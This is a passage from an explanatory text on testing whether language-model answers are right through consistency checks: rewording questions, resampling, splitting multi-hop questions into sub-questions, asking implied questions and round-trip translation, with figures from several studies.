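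| Wording | Reply | Group |
|---|---|---|
| What was the capital of Brazil in 1950? (original) | Brasília | 1 |
| Which city was Brazil's capital in 1950? | Rio de Janeiro | 2 |
| In 1950, what city served as the capital of Brazil? | Rio | 2 |
| Name the Brazilian capital as of 1950. | Salvador | 3 |
| Which city had the status of national capital in Brazil in 1950? | Rio de Janeiro, until 1960 | 2 |
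| A traveller visited Brazil's capital in 1950. Which city was it? | Rio de Janeiro | 2 |

Rio de Janeiro is correct, because the government did not move to Brasília until 1960. Comparing the replies letter by letter would give five different answers instead of three, so the program has to sort them by meaning.

Stability scores differ in what they measure. The share of replies in the largest group is 4 out of 6, or 67%, but this score applies to "Rio de Janeiro", which the model did not give to the original question. The share of rewordings that match the original answer is 0 out of 5, so "Brasília" fails the check. The mean pairwise similarity compares every reply with every other. Here 6 of the 15 pairs match, which gives 0.40, a measure of agreement across all the replies rather than support for any one answer.

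Pairwise similarity can also be a matter of degree:

S = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of replies i and j

Here eᵢ is the embedding of reply i, a list of numbers that a program computes from its text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and it equals 1 for identical replies.

Bad rewordings should be thrown out because they can make a right answer look wrong or a wrong answer look right. "What is the capital of Brazil?" drops the date, and a model will correctly reply "Brasília". If the tester kept that version, the wrong original answer would match 1 out of 6 replies instead of 0 out of 5.

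### Predicting whether each answer is right

An early direct test came from Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They started from PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions in 16 categories such as occupation, capital and film director. Each category uses one template, for example "What is X's occupation?" The researchers wrote 3 to 10 more templates for each category by hand, such as "What does X earn a living as?", and filled in the names, bringing the total to 118,643 questions.

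Five open models from 2022 and 2023, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, answered all of them with greedy decoding, meaning the model always picks the most likely next word. A question's stability was S, the mean pairwise similarity of the answers to all its wordings. For comparison, the researchers also sampled ten answers to each original question at a temperature of 0.5 and computed S for those answers, as a form of resampling agreement.

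They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns such scores into a probability *p* that the original answer is right:

log(p / (1−p)) = b₀ + b₁ · stability + b₂ · resampling agreement + …

The fuller versions add the question's category and the popularity of its subject, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. The regression was fitted to 80% of the questions and used to predict the rest.

Even the most accurate model averaged only 22% correct, so a predictor that calls every answer wrong does well without learning anything. The researchers therefore also report results for only the categories where a model got more than 10% right. The figures for Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, are the share of answers that the regression correctly classified as right or wrong.

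| What the prediction uses | All questions | Categories above 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (call every answer wrong) | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Paraphrase stability | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Resampling agreement | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Both | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Both, plus category and popularity | 91.5% | 82.9% |

In the categories above 10%, calling every answer wrong makes 30 mistakes per 100 answers. Using paraphrase stability reduces that to 25, still about one answer in four, and using the two scores together reduces it to 22. Resampling the unchanged question made slightly fewer mistakes than stability, but the regression fit slightly better with stability (McFadden's pseudo-R² of 0.164 versus 0.156), so neither is clearly ahead.

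As with comparisons between benchmarks, stability alone could predict correctness merely because it differs between easy categories, such as colours or sports, and hard ones. The researchers' analysis within single categories partly addresses this concern, because stability still helped separate right answers from wrong ones there, at least for Flan-UL2. For questions about capitals, a rise of one standard deviation in stability multiplied the odds that the model was right by 2.7, with resampling agreement and popularity held fixed. For questions about sports, the multiplier was 1.8. These figures are the published coefficients, which the confidence intervals show to be multipliers of the odds.

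Religion was an exception. All five models answered the questions in that category consistently but were often wrong. These questions have few plausible answers, and a model that replies "Christianity" for almost anyone will do so however the question is worded.

### How often the answer changes

Lunardi and colleagues tested models on six wordings of each question, keeping the answer options in a fixed order. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and three or four different answers to about 2% to 6%. The averages probably understate the problem for useful models, because they include weak models that seem to have picked the same option number for nearly every question.

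Free-form answers also change when a question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues marked each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On 30% of the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's answers to different wordings did not all get the same mark. The figure was 21% on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, 15% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 8% on harder mathematics problems. The SimpleQA and TruthfulQA figures are undercounts, because two different wrong answers get the same mark.

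GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when each question took its most common mark across wordings, but the two marks differed on 14% of the questions. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family were more consistent across wordings than smaller ones, and long written reasoning also improved consistency, but neither eliminated the conflicts. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters still received conflicting marks on 35% of the SimpleQA questions.

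Models that read images show the same pattern. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue changed 8% to 23% of their answers when the question was reworded, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Detectors built on rewording

Several detectors score a single answer by how well it agrees with the answers to paraphrases of the question. They assume that the answers that change are the wrong ones, but how often answers change does not show whether this is true.

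Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, asked three small models ten rewordings of each multiple-choice science question and used the share of responses giving the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. The four styles of rewording were swapping words for synonyms, restructuring the sentence, rewriting it more freely, and adding detail.

They also offer a theory of why the share of rewordings that yield an answer is informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and let *m* be A's lead over B in the model's internal scores. The model's own probability for A is then 1/(1+e⁻ᵐ). A rewording adds a random amount ε to the lead, and the model answers A whenever m + ε is above zero. If ε follows the standard logistic distribution, the chance of that is also 1/(1+e⁻ᵐ). The share of rewordings that yield A therefore estimates the model's probability for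 A, which users of closed models often cannot see. With a lead of 0.5, about 62% of rewordings yield A, and with a lead of 4, about 98% do. On this theory, rewording reveals answers about which the model was undecided, but it will seldom overturn a wrong answer that the model strongly favours.

The score worked far better for some models than others. For Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the AUROC was 0.85 with synonym rewordings and 0.60 with resampling. For Llama 2 13B, synonym rewording did worse than resampling on all three benchmarks (0.72 against 0.75 on ARC-Challenge).

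Mistral's high AUROC came with lower accuracy. A single greedy answer to the original question was right 74% of the time, while the most common answer was right 62% of the time across synonym rewordings and 53% across freer rewritings. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. The scattered replies to a garbled question are easy to recognise as unreliable, so the rewordings may have created some of the errors that the detector caught. The Brier score, which also penalises lost accuracy, improved only from 0.517 to 0.512 for Mistral with synonyms.

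*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests the original answer against answers to reworded questions. It asks a model for ten equivalent versions of the question, uses a second prompt to reject any that are not equivalent, and collects one answer to each remaining version. It then uses another prompt to check whether the original question and answer together mean the same as each reworded question and its answer. The error score is the share of "no" verdicts.

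In their example, GPT-3.5 was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" several times and always answered no, giving factors such as 7 and 13. When asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", it correctly answered yes. The contradiction revealed an error that resampling the original question had not.

Some published scores come from flawed tests. On 500 questions about prime numbers, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.659 for resampling. But every number was prime, and the researchers wrote all the wrong answers themselves, as "No, it is not a prime number," so a program that rejected every "no" would have scored 1.0. A second test, about US senators, had the same flaw with "yes" and "no" swapped.

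Two sets of open questions with human-checked answers are more informative. Rewording had an AUROC of 0.81 on one set and 0.77 on the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for resampling. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and rewording still led by 5 to 8 points.

A larger recent comparison, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026), suggests the opposite. It scored answers by resampling agreement and by paraphrase agreement as baselines for its own method, which puts a neutral sentence before the question. The AUROCs are averages over 16 models.

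| Benchmark | Resampling agreement | Paraphrase agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| School statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Paraphrase agreement came second on all six benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.03. Wu and colleagues note that paraphrasing has a known weakness, which is that it can change a question's meaning, and this could explain a gap of that size. The task mattered much more than the method, since both scores work well on arithmetic and are close to chance on the statistics questions.

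Rewording also takes more model calls than resampling. With ten versions, the *SAC3* recipe uses one call to write them, ten to check them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the answers, while resampling needs only the last two steps. Combining the two methods improved results in the PopQA test, so a tester with a fixed number of calls might split them between rewordings and repeated samples and compare the results on a few dozen questions with known answers.

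### Setting up the check

Rewording questions by hand is safest, and templates make it practical when many questions share a form. One rewording of "What is the capital of X?" covered 645 PopQA questions. For mixed questions, researchers usually have a language model write the rewordings. If the model being tested also writes them, as in Yang and colleagues' work, it can misread a question, carry the misreading into the rewording, and then give the same wrong answer to both versions. Using a different model to write the rewordings avoids this.

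Methods differ in how much of the task the writer sees. Yang and colleagues hid the answer options so they would not influence the rewording. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) gave the writing models the options and the correct answer to keep them on point. In real use, supplying the correct answer requires an answer key, and a writer that knows the answer may hint at it in the reworded question.

Some questions do not suit the method. Choi dropped questions that came with a passage, had blanks to fill in, were longer than three sentences or had fewer than ten words, since very short questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning. After these and a few similar exclusions, 72% of the everyday-knowledge questions in one source remained, but only 4% of those from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

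Around five rewordings are enough for most purposes. *SAC3* found that the gains faded after five, and recommends two to four to save money. Yang and colleagues found the best Brier score at about five samples. Requiring complete agreement also becomes stricter as rewordings are added. Lunardi and colleagues found that each added version lowered the share of questions that got the same answer to every version, so a threshold set with three versions does not carry over to ten.

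With greedy decoding, any difference between the answers to two wordings comes from the wording, because nothing else varies. Sampling adds chance variation. Suppose a model answers yes 80% of the time and no 20%, whatever the wording. Single samples from two wordings will then disagree in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), although the wording has no effect. This mixture can help flag errors, since both kinds of variation carry information, but it misleads a tester who wants to know whether the model understood the question. Yang and colleagues got their best overall balance of accuracy and calibration from greedy answers to reworded questions.

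Each wording needs its own conversation, as with negation. Faghih and colleagues had models write several rewordings of a question and then answer with all of them in context. Most models gave more correct answers, but Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 76% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, up from 48%, mainly because it declined to answer less often. Its correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%.

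### Deciding whether two replies mean the same

Multiple-choice replies are easy to compare. Free text calls for a judge, and each kind of judge has its own errors.

Cosine similarity suits short answers. For example, Rabinovich and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.70 between "politician" and "german politician". They also scored the pair with a program that estimates whether one text follows from another, which gave 0.075 in one direction and 0.588 in the other. Earlier research they cite found such programs more reliable than cosine similarity for answers of a sentence or more.

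Cosine similarity gives partial credit to answers that contradict each other, though. One model, asked five times for the capital of Benin, replied Cotonou, Bamako, Abidjan, Bamako and Bamako. These replies scored 0.52 on cosine similarity. Strict matching gives 0.30, since only 3 of the 10 pairs agree. The capital is Porto-Novo, so all five replies were wrong.

A language model can judge directly whether two replies agree in meaning. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on their own machines for tens of millions of comparisons. The judge should receive each question along with its answer, as in *SAC3*, because a rewording can reverse the expected reply. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" A judge may also find that reply A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Grouping the replies by meaning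 then gives results that depend on the order of comparison, so it is simpler to compare each reply only with the original answer.

Faghih and colleagues marked each reply as correct or incorrect. This works for research on models but not for checking a single answer in practice, because it requires the answer key that the check is supposed to replace and counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

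### Changing the order of the options

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is another way to reword it, because the correct option is the same in any order. The tester has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. Shuffling also catches a model that always picks the same position. One random shuffle of four options leaves the same text in a given position only a quarter of the time, and seven independent shuffles all do so in about 1 case in 16,000.

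Choi asked each question in three wordings and eight option orders, for a total of 24 prompts, and counted a wording as mastered only if the model chose the right option in all eight orders. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters mastered only one or two of the three wordings on 16% of the questions from ARC, 18% from MMLU, 30% from CommonsenseQA and 39% from a set of mathematics problems. Ding shuffled the options of graduate-level questions and found that a preference for certain positions also affects newer tests.

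### Rewordings that change the question

Automatic rewording tends to introduce small errors. Rabinovich and colleagues quote a program that turned "Who is the composer of 'Perfect'?" into "Who is the vocalist of 'Perfect'?" One prompt used by Yang and colleagues includes an example to imitate that has the same fault. The original question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands. The rewording changes the meaning by asking two questions, how George can produce the most heat and "which part of the skin would be most effective".

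A tester should therefore filter the rewordings once they are written. Faghih and colleagues used a three-stage filter with thresholds that others can copy. A rewording had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, and a program that scored whether each version implied the other had to give at least 0.75 in both directions. The researchers' conclusions did not change when they repeated the analysis with several judges and stricter rules.

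*Hallucination-R1* (2026) introduces a model that writes rewordings meant to expose unstable answers. Those that broke an answer were not longer or more grammatically complex than those that left it intact, at least with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, so testers cannot choose effective rewordings by their look. Searching for a rewording that breaks an answer also makes errors harder to detect. With enough attempts, a tester may break many right answers too, and a failure is then weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

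A tester who knows some of the answers can check the filter by comparing accuracy on the reworded and original questions, which should be close if the filter works. Accuracy mostly changed by no more than 5 points in the filtered set of Faghih and colleagues, while the unfiltered rewordings of Yang and colleagues lowered Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 12 to 22 points. If the questions come from a public benchmark, a moderate drop may instead occur because the original wording was in the model's training data, which Lunardi and colleagues suspect for older benchmarks. Questions that the tester wrote privately don't have this problem.

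### When agreement comes cheaply

Agreement means less when there are few possible answers. If a model guesses at random on six wordings of a yes/no question, its most common answer makes up 66% of the replies on average. With four options, the figure is 47%. A score of 0.67 is no better than guessing on a yes/no question, but on a question with dozens of plausible answers, such as the one about the city in Brazil, it would be strong evidence that the model favours one answer. Using one threshold for all formats will therefore let too many yes/no answers pass.

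Default answers are a bigger problem than random guesses, because a default agrees across all six wordings every time, while random guesses rarely do (3% of the time for yes/no questions). The religion questions in PopQA probably had this problem, as did the models that always chose the same option number. A tester can look for defaults without an answer key by counting how often each answer occurs across all questions of one kind. If a model answers "Christianity" for 80% of the people in a list that includes many from Asia, getting that answer for one of them under every wording is weak evidence that it is correct. Asking whether the person was a Buddhist, a Muslim or a Christian, with the options shuffled, tests the same belief but makes a default answer less likely.

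Training can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate a question, reword it and check that the answer stays the same. Their accuracy rose in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, on mathematics problems, the average spread of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across wordings fell from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%. A tester who had estimated how often wrong answers pass a consistency check on the old version would have to measure it again on the new one.

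## Checking an answer against its sub-questions and consequences

When a question depends on two or more facts, a tester can ask for each fact separately, which makes the model reach the answer by a different route. If the tester only rewords the question, the model still has to find and combine the facts in one go, so it may repeat the same mistake. The tester can also start from the answer and ask about things that must be true if it is right.

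### Splitting the question

A tester can check a model's answer to "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" by asking its sub-questions in separate conversations. The tester first asks the full question and records the reply as the direct answer. In a new conversation, the tester asks "Who directed *Jaws*?" and the model replies "Steven Spielberg". In a third, the tester uses that reply to ask "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" and records the step-by-step answer. If the step-by-step answer is Cincinnati, the direct answer passes if it is also Cincinnati and fails if it is Los Angeles. Researchers call these two-hop questions, and the fact in the middle (here, Spielberg) is the bridge.

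The last sub-question has to contain the model's own reply, even if the tester suspects it is wrong, because filling in the correct director would require an answer key.

Comparing the two answers by the words they share can miss a conflict, as cosine similarity can. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) score agreement on some questions by shared words. When they need a yes-or-no verdict, they count a score of 0.5 or more as agreement. By that rule "Columbus, Ohio" agrees with "Cincinnati, Ohio", because half the words match.

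### Asking what must be true if the answer is right

If the answer is Cincinnati, the correct answers to several other questions follow.

| Type of implied question | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Was the director of *Jaws* born in Cincinnati? | Yes |
| Necessary condition | Was the director of *Jaws* born in the United States? | Yes |
| Exclusion | Was the director of *Jaws* born in Los Angeles? | No |
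| Reverse | Which director of a 1975 film about a shark was born in Cincinnati? | Steven Spielberg |

Checking a necessary condition often fails to catch a mistake because a wrong answer can meet the condition too. Los Angeles, for example, is also in the United States. The exclusion question is stricter, but the tester has to guess which wrong answer the model might give.

In *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh wrote rules that generate such questions automatically from a question and its answer, and applied them to questions about images and text passages. To check that the implied answers followed, they showed people an original question and its answer, without the image or passage, and asked them the implied question. For the image questions, people answered 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct.

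The image models of the time did much worse. One answered that a picture showed one bird, then answered no when asked if there was one bird, yes when asked if there were two, and no when asked if there were any. Replies were consistent for 87% to 92% of necessary conditions, 73% to 81% of equivalent questions and 42% to 50% of exclusions, where guessing would give 50%. In the examples, the expected reply is yes for necessary conditions and equivalent questions and usually no for exclusions, so a tendency to answer yes could explain part of the pattern.

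Ribeiro and colleagues measured average consistency, not whether the consistent answers were more often right. Training on implied questions raised the image models' consistency on new questions of the same kind from 72–75% to 94–95%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On implied questions written by people, consistency rose only to 76–78%.

In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) tried to predict whether a model's answer to an everyday-knowledge question was right. For each question, they took facts from a database that linked the question's concepts, such as "books are used for school", and turned them into yes/no questions. They paired each one with a false version, because some small models said yes to nearly everything. The share of these background questions a model got right was "somewhat predictive"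 of whether it answered the main question correctly.

The test has two limits. The background facts share concepts with the main question but don't imply its answer, so a model can get them wrong and the main question right without contradicting itself. The researchers also used average precision as their measure, and a random score's average precision equals the model's accuracy. Their finding that larger models were more consistent may partly reflect those models' higher accuracy.

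### What each combination of outcomes means

With an answer key, a tester could sort every two-hop question by whether the AI answered the sub-questions and the direct question correctly. The table uses the *Jaws* question as an example, with George Lucas, who was born in Modesto, as the wrong director.

| Parts | Direct answer | Replies | Likely reason | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
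| Right | Right | Spielberg, Cincinnati; Cincinnati | The model has both facts and combines them | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | Spielberg, Cincinnati; Los Angeles | The model has both facts but doesn't combine them | Fail, and the answer is wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Lucas, Modesto; Cincinnati | A shortcut, a memorised answer or a slip in the parts | Usually fail, a false alarm |
| Wrong | Wrong, same error | Lucas, Modesto; Modesto | Both routes use the same false fact | Pass, although the answer is wrong |
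| Wrong | Wrong, different error | Lucas, Modesto; Los Angeles | The model lacks the knowledge | Fail, and the answer is wrong |

Without an answer key, the tester sees only whether the answer passes or fails.

Older systems often answered a question correctly while getting at least one of its sub-questions wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three systems on 1,000 two-hop questions with human-verified sub-questions. The systems read Wikipedia paragraphs that contained the answer. Each system got at least one sub-question wrong in 50% to 60% of the questions it answered correctly. With more lenient grading of near matches, the figure was 38% to 49%.

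The systems had learned a shortcut. One question was what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A system could answer "1999" by finding "Guns N' Roses" in a paragraph and taking the date beside it, without identifying the film. When asked to name the film, it gave the wrong one.

Tang and colleagues' published counts also show that the final answer was right 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the system, when both parts were right, and 38% to 49% of the time when at least one part was wrong. Nearly all of this difference came from the second part. The final answer was right 55% to 64% of the time when the system got the first part right, and 50% to 62% of the time when it got the first part wrong, so identifying the bridge hardly mattered. These figures don't measure a check that a tester could run on new questions,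 because calculating them required an answer key for the parts, and the second sub-question came with the correct bridge filled in.

Shortcuts also complicate the check when a model gives probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the confidence in a two-hop answer to equal the confidence in the first part times the confidence in the second, given the first. A model that is 90% sure of the director and 80% sure of that director's birthplace should be 72% sure of the whole answer, if that answer counts as right only when both parts are right. But a model can also reach the right city with the wrong director, so 72% is better treated as a minimum. A confidence of 40% in the whole answer would contradict the other two figures, but a confidence of 80% would not necessarily do so.

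### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

In the opposite case, known as the compositionality gap, a model answers each sub-question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed some of the combined questions even though they could answer both parts. The 2025 study found the same gap in newer models, including versions of Llama 3, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

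The gap between answering sub-questions and answering the combined question is large in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the sub-questions correctly at each step, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A tester can look for this error without an answer key by checking whether the direct answer matches the reply to the first sub-question.

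Language also matters. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that in a multilingual test, models got up to 18% of two-hop questions wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models for facts such as the birthday of a person's friend, where the friend was one of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group, the models mostly failed the combined question even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

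One explanation involves the stack of layers through which a language model processes its input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports earlier findings that the model often retrieves the bridge correctly but doesn't use it in the higher layers. If it identifies Spielberg in a late layer, few layers remain for looking up his birthplace. Asking the parts separately gives each lookup the full stack.

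### How much more often passing answers are right

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the check in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models could not look anything up. A language model split the questions into parts, and people verified every split. The models answered each question directly and then step by step, and another model judged whether the two final answers meant the same thing.

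They summarise the results with a "reliability multiplier", the number of right direct answers that pass divided by the number of right direct answers that fail. For GPT-5.1, it was 27.7 on one dataset. The multiplier ignores wrong answers, so a useless check that passed 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones would score 19. But the study also reports the accuracy and the rate of agreement, and readers can combine these with the multiplier to calculate the accuracy of the answers that pass and of those that fail.

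| Model and dataset | Direct answers that are right | Answers that pass | Right after a pass | Right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 54% | 60% | 69% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1, FRAMES | 72% | 70% | 87% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 25% | 28% | 52% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FRAMES | 27% | 24% | 71% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B, MuSiQue | 12% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B, FRAMES | 12% | 10% | 58% | 6% |

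In these six cases, an answer that passes is two to nine times as likely to be right as one that fails. A pass from a weak model is still poor evidence, because about 70% of the Qwen3 8B answers that pass on MuSiQue are wrong. For GPT-5.1, 76% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers pass on MuSiQue, while 84% of right answers and 32% of wrong answers pass on FRAMES.

For GPT-5.1, the AUROC of the step-by-step check ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 across the six datasets. Madhwal and colleagues also report F1 for the error flag, but F1 overstates how well the check works when a model is usually wrong. For Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue, the check's F1 was 0.89, while flagging every answer would have scored 0.94.

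A failed check is a reason to doubt the direct answer, but it doesn't show that the step-by-step answer is right. Among the disagreements the researchers classified for the strongest models, both answers were wrong 67% of the time.

Bottman and colleagues compared the check with agreement among resampled answers. They tested twelve models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 403 to 625 two-step questions from each of four datasets, using sub-questions written by people. Much of the paper concerns averages, such as a correlation of 0.86 to 0.94 between a model's accuracy and how often its direct and step-by-step answers agreed. For single answers, the researchers fitted a regression that also included agreement among ten samples and how much the samples varied in meaning. With those two measures held fixed, full agreement between the direct and step-by-step answers, compared with none, multiplied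 the odds that the direct answer was right by about 3 on one dataset and 5 on another.

Adding the check to three resampled answers raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16 over the three samples alone. The test favours the check in two ways. The combination takes six model calls, while the baseline takes three. The samples also came with written reasoning, unlike the direct answer, and the researchers compared them only with each other. If all three samples are Cincinnati and the direct answer is Los Angeles, the samples agree perfectly even though the direct answer is wrong. With ten samples as the baseline, the gain was smaller but still clearly above zero on all four datasets.

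For five models that reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, resampling agreement predicted correctness better than the sub-question check, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Answers that passed both checks were right 43 to 62 percentage points more often than answers that failed both, but that difference doesn't show how much the sub-question check contributed.

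### The same fact asked alone and inside a longer request

A tester can also pick out one fact from a long answer and ask for it alone. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question by itself and then a single request for all five facts.

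Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both for 73% to 78% of the facts. This is not the share of facts on which the two answers agreed, because two different wrong answers also count as a match. The study doesn't report how often an answer was right when both formats gave the same answer. It does report an average score, with each fact counting as +1 if the model was right both times, −1 if it was wrong both times, and 0 otherwise. The lowest score was −0.51. With 75% matching results, that means the model was right both times on about 12% of the facts and wrong both times on about 63%.

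When the long answer and the answer to the separate question differed, the separate answer was usually right. Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. A tester who can check only part of a long answer should therefore start near the end.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy on the next fact rose to 57% after four correct facts in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. They describe this as momentum, in which errors lead to more errors. But differences between topics could produce the same pattern, because half the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, where a model is likely to get most facts wrong anyway.

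### How the check goes wrong

The sub-questions may be wrong or ambiguous, so answering them may not answer the original question. One example from Madhwal and colleagues asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, and its first sub-question asks for the founding members. If those are the six countries that formed the European Economic Community in 1957, the answer is Germany. If they are the twelve that signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, it is Denmark. A model that uses one reading for the direct answer and the other for the sub-questions will fail the check without getting a fact wrong. Madhwal and colleagues note that weaker models often struggle to write good sub-questions, although a model with 70 billion parameters produced usable ones in most of the cases they inspected.

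**Errors in the parts.** A mistake in any part can make a correct direct answer fail the check. If each part is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every part is right is 81% with two parts and 59% with five. Strong models are vulnerable to these false alarms because they gain little from working step by step. GPT-5.1's step-by-step answers were less accurate than its direct answers on five of the six datasets, and 24% of its correct direct answers on MuSiQue failed the check.

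Putting all the sub-questions into one prompt reduces false alarms, but it makes the two routes less independent. For GPT-5.1 on FRAMES, it lowered the share of right answers that failed the check from 16% to 10%, but raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 32% to 50%. On MuSiQue, it lowered the share of right answers that failed from 24% to 16% and barely changed the share of wrong answers that passed.

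The same first-step error can affect both the direct and the step-by-step answer. A model that thinks George Lucas directed *Jaws* will answer "Modesto", Lucas's birthplace, either way. The risk is greater when the parts come from the model's own reasoning. For the five reasoning models, Bottman and colleagues extracted the first sub-question and its answer from the model's written reasoning, then asked only the second part again. A wrong answer to the first part therefore carried over into both final answers. Asking the first part again avoids this copying, but the model may still make the same mistake. A reverse question can expose it. If the model is asked which films George Lucas directed in the 1970s and lists *THX 1138*, *American Graffiti* and *Star Wars* but not *Jaws*, it has contradicted its first step.

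## Converting an output back: round trips in translation and code

A reverse question starts from an answer and asks for a piece of the original question. A round trip uses the whole output to rebuild the input. In the forward step, a model turns an input into an output, for example by translating an English sentence into Italian. In the backward step, the same model or another one turns the output back into the form of the input. The tester compares the rebuilt input with the original, and the output passes if they match.

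Programmers have long tested software this way. For example, a file that a program compresses and then decompresses has to come out unchanged. The method is attractive for AI outputs because the tester can make the comparison in a form they can read. Someone who knows no Italian can still compare an English sentence with the version translated back from Italian.

### Two steps, one verdict

A round trip is meant to test the forward step, but a mistake in either step can make it fail. Suppose each step is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and no two errors cancel. Of 100 outputs, 10 are wrong, and all 10 fail. Errors in the backward step also make 9 of the 90 correct outputs fail. So 19 outputs fail, and 10 of them, or about 53%, are wrong.

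In practice some errors do cancel. In the terms of the first section, *s* is now the share of right outputs that the backward step restores, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that come back matching the original anyway. With *a* for the accuracy of the forward step,

P(wrong given fail) = (1−a)(1−w) / ((1−a)(1−w) + a(1−s))

The table keeps *a* at 0.9 and changes the backward step.

| Backward step | *s* | *w* | Outputs that fail, of 100 | Failing outputs that are wrong | Passing outputs that are right |
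|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the forward step | 0.9 | 0 | 19 | 53% | 100% |
| More accurate | 0.98 | 0 | 12 | 85% | 100% |
| Less accurate | 0.7 | 0 | 37 | 27% | 100% |
| Hides some wrong outputs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 16 | 44% | 96% |
| Hides nearly all wrong outputs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 90% |

Using a more accurate model for both steps does not eliminate the problem of false alarms. When the two steps have the same accuracy, a, and their errors never cancel, the share of flags that mark a real error in the first step simplifies to 1/(1+a). That share is 63% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 50% for one that is right 99% of the time. The better model raises far fewer flags, but about half of them are still false alarms.

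A correct output can also fail the round-trip check when the conversion back is correct. *SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for testing translation software, notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. "The doctor saw the patients" can therefore be translated correctly into Chinese and then correctly back into English as "The doctor saw the patient."

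### Bad translations that come back perfect

Users of the first free online translators often judged them by translating a text into another language and back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether that made sense, and he collected examples of bad translations that came back correctly and good translations that came back garbled. The Babelfish website turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is nonsense in Portuguese, and then turned that back into "tit for tat". It also translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, which came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

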